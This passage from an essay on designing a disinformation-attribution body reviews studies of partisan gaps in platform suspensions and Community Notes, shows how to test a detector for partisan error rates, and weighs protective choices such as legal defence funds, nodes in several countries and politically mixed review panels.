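Many of these attacks rest on the claim that researchers and platforms treat conservatives unfairly, and platforms' enforcement has been uneven. In a 2024 *Nature* article, Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users. They found that Twitter suspended users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag during the 2020 election 4.4 times as often as users who had shared a pro-Biden one.

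The researchers measured how often each group shared links to low-quality news sites, to see whether behaviour could explain the gap. Because professional fact-checkers might be biased, the researchers also used site ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and from Republicans alone. By every measure, the Trump supporters shared far more low-quality links. They also scored higher on a bot detector. In simulations, rules that ignored politics still suspended more of them. The study couldn't establish why Twitter suspended any given account, so bias may also have played a part.

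In 2025, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found a smaller gap in X's Community Notes. A note appears only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, so one camp can't easily impose its view. Notes still flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

These are good reasons not to treat unequal totals as proof of bias. But both studies are mainly about misleading content, which an attribution body doesn't judge, and neither can show whether the body's own detectors are fair. In the Telegram experiment, detectors that ignored politics still wrongly flagged some camps far more often than others.

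Running the detector on the comparison group of genuine accounts can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of the 4,000 accounts that support the water sale and 100 of the 4,000 that oppose it. The analysts then run it on 200 verified residents from each camp. If it wrongly flags four in each group, or 2%, it would make at most about 80 mistakes per camp, far too few to explain a gap of 900. If it instead wrongly flags 16 supporters and two opponents, the error rates are 8% and 1%. That seven-point difference is more than three times its standard error of about two points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the body should fix the detector before publishing anything. The body should also plant the same artificial campaign in each camp to test whether the detector misses more fake accounts on one side.

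### Protective choices and their costs

| Attack | Design choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The body works for the government | Public log of contacts with officials | Some officials will stop sending tips |
| It gets posts taken down | No removal requests | Fake accounts may stay online until after the vote |
| Lawsuits that drain its money | Shared legal defence fund | Perhaps €300,000 a year |
| Visa bans and foreign-agent laws | Nodes in several countries | Duplicate staff and storage, and more places where someone can sue |
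| It catches only one side | Politically mixed review panel | Slower reviews, with a risk of leaks and deadlock |
| It excuses its own country's politicians | The same tests for domestic and foreign actors | Powerful enemies at home and fewer willing funders |

The claim about 22 million censored tweets would have been easier to refute if the Election Integrity Partnership had published its tickets and its dealings with officials as it went along. An institution that never requests removals can still be accused of doing so, because platforms will probably delete the accounts its reports list, and critics can call the list a disguised removal request. But anyone can examine the evidence published with the list, and the account holders can reply, which they couldn't do with the partnership's private tickets.

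**Legal defence.** Suppose a body has a 10% chance each year of facing a lawsuit that costs €3 million. The average cost is €300,000 a year, but a body that set aside that amount would need ten years to save enough for one case. Ten similar bodies that pooled their contributions could pay for one in the first year. Three or more of the ten would be sued in the same year only about 7% of the time if lawsuits were independent, but they often aren't. America First Legal sued several institutions at once, so the fund needs a reserve for more than one such case.

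Money for lawyers isn't enough if the host institution gives up on the work. DiResta is grateful that Stanford spent millions on legal defence, but she says it did not want to answer false claims in public. Before a university joins the network, it should agree in writing to defend its staff for as long as a case lasts and to let the network correct false statements about them.

Two nodes in different countries should hold the full evidence for every case from the beginning, so that one can finish the case if a court or government stops the other. Moving files abroad after a subpoena arrives could count as obstruction. Platform data that a regulator has released only to vetted researchers can't be copied this way. Analysts should also be able to do every job remotely, so that a visa ban doesn't stop their work.

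A panel with members from rival parties could split along party lines, so it is better used to review disguised versions of closed cases. Half the members would receive a file in which the suspicious accounts support the sale, and the other half would receive an otherwise identical file in which the accounts oppose it. If the two halves reached different conclusions, the difference would reveal bias in the panel. Famous cases would be hard to disguise, so the panel should mostly review obscure ones. It should publish its results but have no power to block a finding, since that would give each party a veto.

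**Domestic actors.** Investigating only foreign campaigns would not reliably protect a body from attack, and it would exclude cases like the water vote. The Election Integrity Partnership might have made fewer enemies under such a rule, since most of the rumours it tracked were American. But the State Department's Global Engagement Center had a foreign mandate, and its opponents still accused it of censoring Americans.
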